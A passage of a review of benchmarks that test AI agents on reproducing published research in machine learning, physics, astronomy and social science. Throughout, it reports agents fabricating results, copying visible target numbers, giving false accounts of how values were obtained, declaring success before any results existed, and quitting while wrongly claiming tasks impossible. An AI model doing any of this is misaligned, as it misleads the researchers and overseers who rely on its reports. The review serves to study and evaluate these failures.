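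The judge is therefore least accurate on the items that supply most of the points. A 2025 score fairly indicates how far an agent got, but small differences between agents may come from the grading. Accuracy also depends on which model is the judge. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* grades written code with GPT-4o-mini, which scored only 0.59 on written-code items in this test, compared with 0.45 for random grading.

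### Scores in 2026

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, ran the full benchmark on all 20 papers with newer models. They allowed 24 hours and one GPU per paper and used GPT-5.4 as the judge. They also tested their own scaffold, AiScientist, in which a coordinating agent hands work to specialist agents that read the paper, set priorities, write code and run experiments.

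| Model | Scaffold | Average score (%) | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 29.5 | $33.05 |
| GLM-5 | BasicAgent | 22.6 | $4.90 |
| GLM-5 | IterativeAgent | 22.4 | $54.90 |
| GLM-5 | AiScientist | 33.7 | $12.20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | BasicAgent | 19.3 | $6.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | IterativeAgent | 20.6 | $27.44 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | AiScientist | 30.5 | $15.67 |

The highest score is 33.7%, up from 26.0% in 2025, though the judge, GPU and time limit also changed. Agents went from 21% on CORE-Bench to nearly solving it in about 15 months, so progress looks much slower on rebuilding than on rerunning. But these runs predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so current agents may score higher. Grading the 20 papers once cost about $832, which Chen and colleagues say limited how often they could repeat the evaluation.

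Forcing GLM-5 to keep working multiplied its cost by eleven but did not change its score. For this model at least, the time limit and early stopping, which both mattered for o1, did not hold the score down.

*PAPERBENCHX* (2026) extends the approach to other sciences, again with a hidden rubric and a clean run. The agent has to build a procedure, including any models and simulations, that others can replay in that field's software.

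### Why a low score is no verdict on the paper

A low PaperBench score mostly reflects how little of the work the agent completed. A result item fails if the clean run contradicts the paper or produces no number. Since the 2025 agents passed so few execution items, missing numbers probably account for most of their failures on results.

Scores for the same paper also vary widely between attempts. o3-mini scored 68%, 54% and 14% in three attempts, with the same scaffold, at a paper on neural score estimation, a method of statistical inference. Since the paper was the same each time, the differences must be due to the agent or the grading.

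Changing the agent can reverse which paper looks harder to reproduce. In runs by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 14% on a reinforcement-learning paper about functional reward encodings and 41% on a paper about stochastic interpolants, a technique for generating data. Gemini 3 Flash in AiScientist scored 35% on the first paper and 19% on the second.

Some of the difficulty comes from incomplete descriptions in the papers. An agent that has to guess a learning rate may miss the published number even when the number is right. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare 8,921 rubric requirements, from PaperBench's papers and three others, with the text of the papers. It judged only 45.4% of the requirements fully specified. Missing settings were the most common gap, at 26.2%, and instructions for obtaining the datasets were nearly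 always incomplete. These are a model's judgements, and PaperBench's addenda fill some of the gaps, but the pattern resembles what Raff recalled of his own failures.

Starace and colleagues do not expect even the papers' original repositories to score 100% on PaperBench, because the repositories are often incomplete or contain bugs, and they lack the required script.

### Losing track over long runs

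A rebuild can take an agent most of a day, and many failures over such a long run have little to do with understanding the paper. The most detailed account of these failures comes from *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents can improve on existing research rather than reproduce it. It uses five papers from 2025 conferences, keeping each paper's data, evaluation code and older methods used for comparison, but removing the paper's own method. The agent has to invent a method that beats the older ones.

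An agent based on GPT-5 attempted each paper three times, with 12 hours and $10 for each attempt. It completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average and beat the older methods in one of the 15 runs. That run also beat the paper's published method. Garikaparthi and colleagues describe the agent in that run as disciplined, tracking its results, changing one thing at a time and recovering from errors without repeating work.

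The other runs usually stopped improving after about nine hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run on each paper another 12 hours and $10, and the agents spent most of the extra time on retries.

They then told the agent the core idea of the missing method, without code or settings, which brings the task closer to reproduction. The results were still below those of the older methods, so the agent mainly struggled to carry ideas out. In one run, the method was supposed to generate artificial experience for training a reinforcement-learning system, and the agent's plan described it faithfully. But the log showed that the store of artificial experience was empty at every checkpoint, and the system's average score was 71, compared with 4,101 in the paper. Without the log, an observer could easily conclude that the method doesn't work, when the agent had never tested it.

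That run also shows the overconfidence that Garikaparthi and colleagues found in many others. The agent declared "Pipeline is in strong state" when the average score was about 17. It made such statements after changing the code or starting a job, before it had results and without first checking that it could reproduce the older methods. When results were poor, agents tended to blame the settings or the length of training instead of reconsidering the approach.

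Agents managed time and computing poorly. They started compute-heavy runs before checking that the code was correct, or left no time for the final evaluation. They were also bad at telling whether a job was still running. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code checked a log file at least six times in the eight hours after it stopped growing. The agent noticed that the timestamp hadn't changed, guessed that the output was buffered, and kept waiting for a job that had crashed. In another run, the GPT-5 agent made the opposite mistake. It took empty logs as a sign of failure and cancelled three training jobs after 52 minutes.

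Garikaparthi and colleagues call a related habit impatience. Once an agent had code that ran, it kept patching that version and rarely tried an alternative.

The agents also lost coherence as the runs went on. Command output filled the model's context window, the agents made more wrong tool calls, and the automatic summaries left out information they needed. Liu and colleagues observed a clear case in a different set of engineering tasks, where an agent had to repair a damaged model. After 19 minutes, the agent tried an approach that failed and dropped it. After 350 minutes, it tried the same approach again, apparently having forgotten the first attempt.

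Better record-keeping seems to help. In AiScientist, agents store their plans, experiment logs and diagnoses in shared files, so a later agent can look up what an earlier one tried. When Chen and colleagues removed this arrangement, the PaperBench score fell by 6.4 points. Removing it hurt most in the later rounds, when agents were refining a system that already ran and forgotten results should matter most.

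It is less clear how much of this applies to current models. With twice the time and money, GPT-5.2-Codex in Codex completed 62.6% of the ResearchGym sub-tasks, though with similar weaknesses. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tested newer models on long research and development tasks, also found that models differ more in reliability than in best performance, so a weaker model can often do the task, but only on a good run. The gap between the strongest and weakest model was 0.237 on the average of three runs and 0.122 on the best of three. The top model, Opus 4.7, averaged 0.739.

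### The same papers with the authors' code

Liu and colleagues also ran a reproduction experiment on 15 papers, 13 of which are among PaperBench's 20. Unlike PaperBench, the experiment let agents use the authors' work. For each paper, one agent had the paper and the authors' repository, while the other had only a structured package of files compiled from both, with the settings, code and reasoning organized for lookup. Both agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ten tasks per paper, and the instructions omitted the expected numbers.

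The agents with the package scored 64.4% and those with the original materials scored 57.4%, on a scale that gives harder tasks more weight. But the package had an unfair advantage because Liu and colleagues had also used PaperBench's rubrics to compile it, so it may have contained details that the graders were looking for. The individual runs are more useful here than the averages.

One of the largest differences was on the paper about functional reward encodings. The original code used JAX, a library for numerical computing. The agent with the repository struggled to get the JAX environment working, completed only three training attempts before its budget ran out, and scored 34%. The other agent rewrote the code in PyTorch, which cut GPU memory use from 30.8 to 1.8 gigabytes. It trained 17 models and scored 53%.

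In this case, an environment failure led to a truncated run. Having the authors' code hurt the first agent because it kept spending its budget on that code. On CORE-Bench, rewriting code was associated with more failures than repairing it, but the original code there was known to run on the agents' machines. When installation would use up the whole budget, writing new code can be better, although that code then needs checking against the paper.

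On one of the two papers from outside PaperBench's 20, the agent with the package reported identical accuracies for every configuration. The judge, which was not told which materials the agent had used, identified the numbers as fabricated. It also caught two agents with the original materials that had failed to complete the training and reported plausible values they had never computed. In total, the judge found fabricated results in three of 30 runs, and it may have missed others.

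Identical accuracies are especially easy to misread. If a paper claims that one configuration works better than another, a table in which every configuration scores the same looks like evidence that there is no difference.

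## Reading failed attempts step by step: physics, astronomy and known findings

A PaperBench score doesn't show where an attempt went wrong, so someone has to check the run log against the right answer to find out. Research groups have done this for papers in astrophysics and physics, and for established findings about language models. The groups had good reason to trust the published answers, so most of the failures they describe are probably the agents' mistakes.

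### Wrong numbers, not missing ones

*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) splits 20 peer-reviewed astrophysics papers into 111 tasks with numerical answers. For most tasks, one of the paper's authors wrote the instructions, and authors also supplied the tolerances for the answers. An expert would need a few minutes for the easiest tasks, such as counting the stars in a catalogue that lie within a certain distance and meet three other conditions. An expert would need several weeks for the hardest tasks, such as writing a program that calculates gravitational forces and measuring its error against a more precise method.

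The agent gets the data and the text of the paper, but Ye and colleagues removed the figures and masked the target numbers. It isn't allowed to download the original code, so it has to rebuild the analysis. It has six hours and is instructed to leave blank any value it can't compute, and never to guess.

| Model | Tasks completed (%) | Average score (%) | Median runtime (minutes) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
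| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88 | 22 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 93 | 19 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89 | 19 | 31 |
| GPT-5 | 87 | 18 | 18 |
| o3 | 76 | 16 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 | 15 | 18 |
| o4-mini | 61 | 14 | 2 |

The abstract's figure of under 20% for the best models applies only to scores that give harder tasks more weight (19% for Sonnet 4.5). Results also varied between attempts. Sonnet 4.5 averages 22%, but scores 39% when only its best attempt at each paper is counted.

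"Completed" appears to mean that the agent submitted an answer. If so, Sonnet 4.5 left about 12% of the tasks blank and answered about 66% wrongly. Some of those wrong answers were partly right, because a task can ask for several values and the agent must get all of them. On PaperBench, the 2025 agents mostly failed to produce numbers at all, whereas here they usually produced one, though it was usually wrong. They may have got further here because the data were already on the machine and the computations were fairly light.

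Results in physics are similar. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 tasks from 11 subfields, each based on a published paper. Experts at Peking University reproduced every paper, and another expert checked each result. They left out papers that omit essential details of the method. The agent gets the paper and instructions, and must write all the code and produce the data behind the paper's figures and tables.

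After each run, a grading agent compares the work with the experts' code and data. It scores the accuracy of the data (60% of the total), the code (30%), understanding of the method (5%) and whether all the files were delivered (5%). The scores below are percentages, averaged over three runs per task.

| Model and scaffold | Method | Code | Data | Files | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex CLI | 78.0 | 43.0 | 21.0 | 92.0 | 34.0 |
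| GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenCode | 72.0 | 36.0 | 16.0 | 90.0 | 28.5 |
| Kimi K2.5, OpenCode | 61.9 | 22.0 | 11.4 | 80.6 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, OpenCode | 63.2 | 19.3 | 8.9 | 84.2 | 18.5 |
| Minimax 2.7, OpenCode | 55.6 | 16.3 | 10.0 | 86.0 | 18.0 |
| GLM-5, OpenCode | 50.5 | 18.8 | 10.6 | 67.0 | 17.9 |

Every agent was much better at describing the method than at getting the numbers right. The best one scored 78% on the method and 21% on the data, and a quarter of its total score came from understanding the paper and submitting the files. No agent reproduced a paper from start to finish, which required more than 90% on all four scores. A run with perfect data and mediocre code would fail this strict standard, but the data scores were so low that it probably excluded few good reproductions.

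Ye and colleagues found a smaller gap in the same direction. Ten of the astrophysics authors read logs from three models and rated them out of five. Sonnet 3.7 averaged 4.26 for understanding the task and 3.39 for carrying it out, o3 averaged 3.25 and 3.03, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 3.08 and 2.81.

### Simplified methods and small mistakes

Ye and colleagues sorted the experts' comments into three types of failure: lack of persistence, conceptual or procedural errors, and technical execution failures. In most of the conceptual or procedural errors, the agent misreads the method. It leaves out a step that an astronomer would know to include, or deliberately writes a simpler version of a procedure that its instructions spell out. Ye and colleagues warn that experts can identify these errors but other readers may miss them.

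One paper studies gas in galaxies that emits light at particular wavelengths. Each of these emission lines is the sum of a narrow and a broad component, and the paper is about the gas that produces the broad component. Sonnet 3.7 separated the two fairly well in an early task. A later task required reusing that separation, but the model wrote new code that fitted a single curve to each line and recorded that the line had no broad component. The earlier code had used the same entry for lines where it searched for a broad component and found none.

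The agent had reported something as not detected when it had only left it out of the model. In the final task it mixed measurements from the proper fit and the single-curve fit, so the properties it reported described neither kind of gas. Someone who saw only the results could think the agent had looked for what the paper found and failed to find it.

In a nuclear physics task described by Qiu and colleagues, the protons and neutrons in the paper's equations shape the field they move in, but the agent solved a simpler equation with a fixed field. Its binding energies and nuclear radii were reasonably close to the reference values, but its energies for individual particles were off by 6 to 14 MeV, far outside the tolerance of 0.5 MeV. A reader could easily take the matching values as evidence that the code works and conclude that the mismatches are errors in the paper.

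An agent can also replace the paper's method with a more familiar one. In a task on quarks, the paper described its model in terms of the quark mass. The agent instead used κ, a parameter common in modern software, and then misread the paper's *k*, a different quantity, as κ. In ReplicationBench, o3 had to calculate a statistical score for choosing how complex a model of a radio instrument should be. It used a different equation from the one given in the paper. The author who read the log noted that the scores rose and fell roughly as they should but peaked in the wrong place. The agent would therefore have picked a different model from the paper's.

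Other agents chose the right method but made a small mistake in the code. Qiu and colleagues call errors in formulas the most pervasive failure on their benchmark. In a task on electrons escaping from atoms in a strong laser field, the agent described the equations correctly but reversed a condition in the code, which excluded the main routes by which the electrons escape. In another task, the agent left out a factor of *i*, the square root of −1, and every value in the output became "not a number".

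Some errors are harder to notice than that last one. In a task on shaping ultrashort laser pulses, the agent omitted a standard reordering step before a Fourier transform. This shifted the pulse by 500 femtoseconds, so the intensity was almost zero in the time window that the paper plots. The program ran without an error message, and its output looked like a measurement with no pulse.

A physicist would probably have suspected the code and tested it on a simple case with a known answer. Qiu and colleagues found almost no such tests in the logs. Agents usually accepted a strange result and seldom traced it to its cause. They also tended to fill gaps in a paper's description with common default settings, without checking whether those settings affected the answer. Some numerical methods can converge on a wrong solution, so a stable answer may still be unrelated to the paper's.

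### From a failed computation to an invented result

Many of the technical failures in ReplicationBench are ordinary. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a script that hung on a large set of simulation files. Sonnet 4 got stuck in a loop, calling its Python tool more than ten times without including any code. Other agents ran out of memory or could not read an old file format.

The agent's next step matters more to an observer. In a task on the motions of stars, Sonnet 3.7 applied the paper's filters and was left with no stars. It suspected an error in the distances, so it checked the units and the distribution of coordinates. After several attempts it still hadn't found the cause, and it switched to a simpler calculation that was wrong. As with the Java package on CORE-Bench, a technical problem led the agent to misread the method, and the result showed no sign of the original problem.

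Agents also gave up early, as they did on PaperBench. Ye and colleagues report that o3 and o4-mini were especially likely to submit while wrongly claiming that a task was impossible or needed too much computing power. The median o4-mini run took two minutes of the six hours allowed.

Agents sometimes submitted a fallback answer or gave a false account of how they had obtained a value. One agent said its value came from "visual inspection", but the scaffold was apparently limited to text, so the agent would have had no plot to look at. A false account is worse for a reader than a blank answer because it describes a measurement that never took place.

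Qiu and colleagues found invented data in several tasks, usually after the same sequence of events. The agent writes a plausible simulation, which crashes, fails to converge or runs too slowly. The agent then fills the output files using a simple formula or fixed values instead of finding the cause. The files have the right names and columns, so the problem is hard to see from them alone.

Their most detailed example is a task on the density matrix renormalization group, a method for calculating the properties of a chain of interacting quantum particles. The chain has too many possible states to store, so the program builds the chain up gradually and keeps only the most important states. It then sweeps back and forth along the finished chain to improve the approximation.

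The agent's code had all the expected parts, but the sweep function only repeated the build-up stage. The figure scripts plotted exponential decay curves using constants the agent had typed in, rather than results from the simulation, and the values in several figures were wrong by orders of magnitude. On the same task, agents also replaced the method with an exact calculation that works for short chains but soon becomes too large for longer ones.

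The instructions prohibited typed-in results. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents lose track of such rules during a long run, so some fabrication would result from lost coherence. That is plausible, but they did not test it, which they could have done by repeating the rule late in the run. The agent may also have typed in results simply because it had no other way to fill in the required files.

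Invented data usually scored very badly on accuracy, but a low score helps detect it only when someone has the true values. If the agent can see the published value, an invented result may match it perfectly. Ye and colleagues tested this by running the agents once with the target numbers left in the papers. Sonnet 3.7's score rose from 19% to 46%, and the scores of o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose by seven to nine points. GPT-5, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 did not score higher. Agents often copied a number after failing several times to compute it, much like the RECLAIM agents that reported a value from the authors' repository.

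So the same broken computation can produce a false confirmation if the agent can see the answer and a false non-replication if it can't. Leaving the result blank is safer in both cases. Ye and colleagues saw improvement after tightening the prompt and the masking, and they report no evidence of guessing in their final runs.

### Missing a finding that is already known

The agents in these physics and astronomy tasks knew which procedure to follow. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) requires the agent to design the experiment as well. Its 30 main tasks come from papers about the behaviour of language models. The agent gets the paper's research question, the data and models to use, and sometimes a budget, but not the method or the conclusion. For example, it may have to find out whether a model answers less accurately when the relevant passage is in the middle of a long text.

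This is looser than reproduction as defined earlier, because the agent may choose a valid design that the paper did not use. But it shows directly how agents miss a real effect. GPT-5.2 breaks the agent's conclusion and the published finding into single claims and compares them. A false negative is a published claim that the agent did not report, and a false positive is a claim by the agent that the paper does not support.

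*FIRE-Bench* tested four agents three times on each task, mostly in August 2025. Claude Code with Sonnet 4 did best, recovering 48.3% of the published claims, with 52.1% of its own claims correct. Codex with GPT-5 recovered slightly more, 49.0%, but 44.8% of its claims were correct. OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, did somewhat worse with GPT-5 and worse still with o4-mini.

Even an agent that could find the effect did not always find it. On a task about whether models can tell they are being tested, Claude Code averaged 66.7 on the combined score (F1), with a standard deviation of 47.1. Two perfect runs and one complete miss would give those figures.

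To explain the misses, the team gave a language model the log, the original paper and the correct conclusion, and asked it to name the agent's error. Authors then reviewed the labels. The main types for missed findings are:

- *Method deviation*: the agent uses a different design from the paper's, for instance by leaving out a control. A related label, *goal deviation*, covers agents that answer a different question.
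- *Unsound implementation*: a fault in the code spoils the results, for instance because the program fails to extract the answers and scores every model at zero.
- *Laziness*: the agent runs the experiment on very few samples.
- *Premature termination*: the agent writes the plan or the scripts and stops without running them. The opposite error, an *endless loop*, has its own label.
- *Analysis failure*: the agent runs the right experiment but draws the wrong conclusion from the data.

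Other labels cover system errors, such as timeouts and missing access keys. For all four agents, most errors were in planning or forming conclusions. Coding and execution problems were less common, so most of these agents got an experiment to run.

#### A careful-looking null result

In one task, the agent had to find out whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher medical costs and longer hospital stays for some racial groups. The original study removed all signs of race from patients' notes, inserted a single racial label, and compared the predictions. *FIRE-Bench* reports that all the agents skipped the removal step and added labels to notes that still contained other clues to race. Claude Code and OpenHands with GPT-5 scored zero on this task.

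Yet one of the final reports in the appendix describes the proper design. The agent wrote that it had removed all racial clues from the notes of 100 patients and made five versions of each. It compared the predictions for each patient, corrected for multiple tests and found no significant differences. It also listed limitations.

The agent could use only 182 of the 500 responses because its program could not read the rest, and it acknowledged that its prompt had probably encouraged the model to ignore race. An editor could still easily take its report for a genuine non-replication. It might be possible to tell from the log whether the agent really removed the clues. If it did, the team's account of the failure is wrong for this run. Otherwise, the agent's report is false.

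The answer key is questionable here too. In the team's worked example for this task, the agent found no reliable difference in predicted hospital costs. The team marked it as missing a finding about recommendations for more expensive procedures and about how the model perceived patients. Those outcomes are related, but the question was about costs and length of stay.

#### Too few samples

An agent can do everything else correctly and still miss an effect because its experiment is too small. Suppose one prompt gives 50% correct answers and another gives 60%, and an agent tests each on 30 different questions. The standard error of the difference is √(0.5 × 0.5/30 + 0.6 × 0.4/30), or about 13 percentage points, which is larger than the effect. The agent would find a statistically significant difference only about 12% of the time. With 400 questions per prompt, it would do so about 80% of the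 time.

A nonsignificant result from 30 questions is therefore almost no evidence against a paper that reports a ten-point effect. Someone summarizing the agent's report may misreport "no significant difference" as "no difference".

Sometimes the task's limits force the agent to use a small sample. In a task on whether models can correct their own reasoning, the agent could make only 300 calls to each model. It had to test three datasets over three rounds of answers, so it used 30 questions per dataset. On one dataset, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 43% to 53% over the rounds, but that is a gain of only three questions.

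Another result from that run was too large to be chance. GPT-4o went from 63% to 97% on school mathematics problems after self-correction, and the agent concluded that self-correction strongly helps stronger models with mathematics. The original paper had concluded that language models cannot yet correct their own reasoning. The weaker GPT-3.5 started at 83% on the same dataset, so GPT-4o's 63% looks suspicious, and the program may have misread some of GPT-4o's first answers. GPT-4o is also newer than the paper, so the paper's conclusion might not apply to it. A larger sample would not show which explanation is right.

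#### Conclusions that contradict the paper

The false positives matter at least as much as the misses, because a reader may take a contrary claim as evidence against the paper. The *FIRE-Bench* team sorted them by their relation to the published finding, as percentages of each agent's false positives:

| Agent | Contradicts it | Unrelated | Too broad | Plausible alternative |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
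| OpenHands, o4-mini | 42.0 | 47.7 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 66.7 | 28.3 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 70.9 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 10.5 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | 65.5 | 10.9 | 12.7 | 10.9 |

For the three stronger agents, about two-thirds of the unsupported claims contradicted the paper. The weakest agent more often made claims that didn't address the question. A better agent may therefore leave more misleading evidence when it fails, because its errors are about the right subject. Only a small share of the unsupported claims were plausible alternatives, though the people judging plausibility already knew the published answer.

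### How far to trust the labels

The studies seem to disagree about which step fails most, but much of the difference comes from their tasks. Qiu and colleagues found that agents failed most often at turning a method into correct code, while the *FIRE-Bench* results point to planning and conclusions. An agent given the full method has less to plan, and an agent that only has to query a language model has simpler code to write. When the FIRE-Bench team added five tasks on analysing neural networks, which needed more computing, failures shifted towards implementation and execution.

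The labels also divide the same behaviour differently:

| What the agent did | Ye and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues | *FIRE-Bench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a simpler method | Conceptual or procedural error | Failure in implementation | Method deviation, a planning error |
| Gave up early | Lack of persistence | No separate label | Premature termination, if it ran nothing |
| Submitted a made-up value | Lack of persistence | Data fabrication | No separate label |
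| Ran out of time or memory | Technical execution failure | Failure in implementation | System error, for timeouts |
| Ran too few samples | No separate label | No separate label | Laziness |

The studies classify an agent's solving an easier equation differently, as an error of understanding, implementation or planning, so adding up the categories across them would be meaningless. Neither Ye and colleagues nor Qiu and colleagues give counts for their types of failure, so their examples show that a failure happens but not how often.

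The astrophysics labels draw on the best expertise, because the people who read the logs had written the papers. But there were only ten readers, and Ye and colleagues do not report how often two readers of the same log agreed. The physics scores depend on the grading agent, and Qiu and colleagues do not report how its grades compare with those of human experts. Access to the experts' own code and data should make grading easier, especially for the accuracy scores.

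A more basic problem with the labels in *FIRE-Bench* is that none of those for missed findings allows for a sound experiment that gave a different answer. The model has to name an error the agent made, and it must look for a planning error before considering an analysis failure. That order probably raises the share of planning errors. The labels for false positives do allow for a plausible alternative answer, but they describe only the conclusion, not the step that led to it.

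Knowing the right answer can also make a reasonable judgement look like a mistake. The paper behind the long-text task found that models do best when the relevant passage is at the beginning or the end. In the team's example of an analysis failure, an agent noticed the advantage at the beginning but missed a "slight" recovery at the end. In another run on that task, accuracy was 42.7% with the passage in the middle and 45.1% with it at the end, which was not a statistically significant difference with 1,000 prompts for each position. If the first agent had similar data, leaving out the recovery may have been sensible caution.

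The team compared the automatic extraction of claims with a human's and reported good agreement (F1 of 0.89). But one of their examples of a perfect match pairs "the last position shows a mild rebound" with advice to put important content at the beginning. These are different claims, and the rebound is part of the finding the agent was supposed to recover.

Newer models would probably score higher on all these benchmarks, and early stopping is the failure they are most likely to have reduced. On ReplicationBench, Sonnet 4.5 worked for a median of 40 minutes, compared with two minutes for o4-mini, but still got most answers wrong. GPT-5.3-Codex, a later model, scored 92% in physics for delivering the required files but only 21% for the data in them.

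## Recomputing social-science results: is the paper or the agent at fault?

An agent's wrong number is easier to trace to its cause in economics or political science than in machine learning or physics. The typical result is a regression coefficient, an estimate of how much an outcome changes when one factor changes and the others stay the same. Most regressions are deterministic, so the same calculation on the same data file gives the same answer every time. A paper may also report a hundred coefficients, and seeing which ones are wrong helps identify the mistake. If only the columns that control for income are off, the agent probably built the income variable differently from the paper.

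*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) began each audit of a paper by reproducing its headline coefficients from the original authors' materials, allowing a difference of up to 15%. This allowance proved unnecessary because the differences were about as small as the rounding in the published tables. So an agent that works without the code and misses by more than rounding has usually made a different choice from the authors. It is harder to tell whether the paper specified the right choice.

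### Comparing coefficients

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues had agents rebuild the tables of 48 economics and political-science papers. The Institute for Replication had already classified all 48 as fully reproducible, so, as on CORE-Bench, an agent's failure to match a published number is no reason to doubt that number.

A language model first reads the paper and writes a description of its methods without any results. It also copies the tables and blanks out the numbers. The agent gets the description, the blank tables and the data, and has to write a Python script that fills in each table. It never gets the paper or the authors' code. In early trials, agents that could see the results often copied them.

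Kohler and colleagues then measure each miss in standard errors. A standard error is roughly how much an estimate would vary if the researchers drew a new sample. If the paper reports a coefficient *b* with standard error *s*, and the agent gets *b′*, the distance is |*b′* − *b*| / *s*. If the distance is at most 1.96, the agent's number is inside the paper's 95% confidence interval.

Suppose a paper finds that a training scheme raises weekly earnings by $25, with a standard error of $10. An agent's estimate of $31 is 0.6 standard errors away, inside the paper's 95% confidence interval, and an estimate of $50 is 2.5 away, outside it. An estimate of $8 is 1.7 away, also inside. But if the agent's standard error is also about $10, that $8 is not significantly different from zero, while the paper's $25 is. An agent's estimate can therefore fall inside the interval and still fail to support the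 paper's conclusion.

The interval is also a lenient test here, because it allows for sampling variation even though the sample is the same. For a stricter measure, Kohler and colleagues also grade every cell by percentage difference, from A (under 2%) to E (60% or more, or the wrong sign), with F for a missing value. The agent that got $8 would receive an E.

### Results by model and scaffold

Kohler and colleagues tested seven combinations of model and scaffold. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode did best. Its coefficients had the same sign as the paper's 91% of the time, compared with 68% for guessing "positive" every time. Over 80% of its coefficients fell inside the interval, and more than half did even for the worst combination.

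These percentages leave out the coefficients that an agent failed to produce. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode produced 86% of those it was supposed to, so only about 70% of the full set fell inside the interval. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code produced 88%, and GLM-5 in OpenCode only 67%. When Kohler and colleagues score whole papers and count missing tables as failures, a different combination of model and agent software ranks first.

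Exact matches were much rarer. The strongest agents reproduced a little over 40% of their coefficients exactly after rounding, so many of the numbers inside the interval came from a somewhat different analysis. Only about a quarter of the best agent's tables earned an A overall.

As on CORE-Bench, the scaffold made a large difference. GPT-5.4 got the sign right 91% of the time in OpenCode but only 75% of the time in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal open-source scaffold. The model, the descriptions and the data were the same, so gaps in the papers can't explain the difference on their own. In OpenCode, the model made more than twice as many tool calls as the other combinations did and used many more of them to read files. In an April 2026 version of the paper, Kohler and colleagues wrote that the better performance there was "due to" greater token usage, but in the current version they claim only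 an association. For a given agent and paper, doubling the text the model generated was associated with a gain of only a tenth of a grade.

The coefficients furthest from the published values often reflect the least serious errors. Kohler and colleagues informally checked coefficients that were far off and found that most were in the wrong units, for instance because the paper reported dollars and the data file used cents. In those cases, the agent's analysis may have been right. In others, the agent had picked the wrong file from several similar ones.

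### Tracing a miss to its source

The error can enter at any step in the sequence that runs from the authors' analysis to their code, the paper, the extracted description of the methods, the agent's script, and the agent's number.

To find the step, GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI starts from the cells that missed, finds the code for them in both the authors' package and the agent's script, and describes how the two differ. A language model then checks each link in turn and assigns a source:

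- *Missing data*: the package lacks a file that the analysis needs.
- *Original error*: the paper omits or contradicts something in the authors' code. This is a fault in the description and does not mean that the finding is wrong.
- *Extractor error*: the paper contains the detail, but the extracted description lost it.
- *Agent error*: the description contains the detail, but the agent did not follow it.

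Errors traced to the original study were the largest group, followed by agent errors. Kohler and colleagues conclude that most errors came from underspecified methods, and fewer from agents misunderstanding the description or not following it. For the strongest agents, agent errors were a fairly small share of the total.

Some of the omissions in their examples are small. One paper left out the codes its data used for political parties. Claude Code assumed that Democrats were coded as 100, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode correctly assumed 200. Another paper reported an F-statistic, a measure of how well a set of variables predicts an outcome, without specifying which version. Claude Code used the default from a Python library and earned a D. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode worked out which version the authors' Stata command produces and earned a B.

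In both cases the paper left out a detail, but only one of the two agents went wrong because of it. The number of "original errors" therefore depends on the agent as well as on the papers. Kohler and colleagues point out that stronger agents have fewer such errors because they are better at guessing the same missing details. An economist might consider the right F-statistic obvious, in which case the second example looks more like a case of an agent lacking ordinary knowledge of the field.

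### How firm the attribution is

Kohler and colleagues checked the labels themselves on 53 differences from four short papers. They confirmed 49 of the differences as meaningful, so the tracing is good at finding where two analyses differ. It is less good at assigning fault. Of the 49 labels for the source of a difference, they judged 33 correct, six incorrect and ten unclear. Labels that attributed the difference to the agent were correct more often (11 of 13) than those that attributed it to the paper (19 of 29, with eight unclear).

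People also found it hard to tell whether the paper or the agent was at fault. Two of the authors independently rated the same 27 differences, and their ratings of the source label matched in only 13, mostly because one of them chose "unsure" more often.

The choice of judge also affects how often the agent is blamed. Kohler and colleagues repeated the last step on 334 differences from nine papers, using Claude Opus 4.6 instead of GPT-5.4. The share of differences blamed on the agent rose from 32.6% to 44.6%.

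| Agent that did the work | Blamed on the agent by GPT-5.4 (%) | Blamed on the agent by Claude (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4, OpenCode | 16.0 | 20.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 22.7 | 20.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex CLI | 23.2 | 41.1 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex CLI | 38.7 | 45.2 |
| GLM-5, mini-SWE-agent | 35.9 | 53.8 |
| GLM-5, OpenCode | 39.6 | 56.2 |
| GPT-5.4, mini-SWE-agent | 50.0 | 68.2 |

Both judges attribute failures to the agent least often for the two combinations at the top of the table, so the contrast between strong and weak agents is fairly firm. The ranking of causes is not firm, because underspecified papers may no longer be the largest group under Claude's labels, where they share the remaining 55% with missing data, extraction errors and unexplained cases.

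One paper's results show how arbitrary the judge's label can be. The paper's first table comes from a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Several agents replaced the paper's procedure with something simpler, as agents did in physics. Claude Code and GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI worked from the same description, but the judge labelled their failures differently. When Claude Code took a simple difference between estimates, the judge blamed the agent. When GPT-5.4 fitted an ordinary regression, the judge blamed the paper for omitting the method, even though the judge also noted that the agent did not implement "the paper's mediation estimator".

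On ten papers, Kohler and colleagues replaced the structured description with ordinary prose that left out the specification of each column. Grades fell by about a third of a step, which was within the variation between repeated runs, and the coefficients were about as accurate as before. This gives little support to the idea that more detail would fix most misses, because a vaguer description should do a lot of harm if missing detail is the main obstacle. However, the test was small, and neither description could supply what the paper itself had left out.

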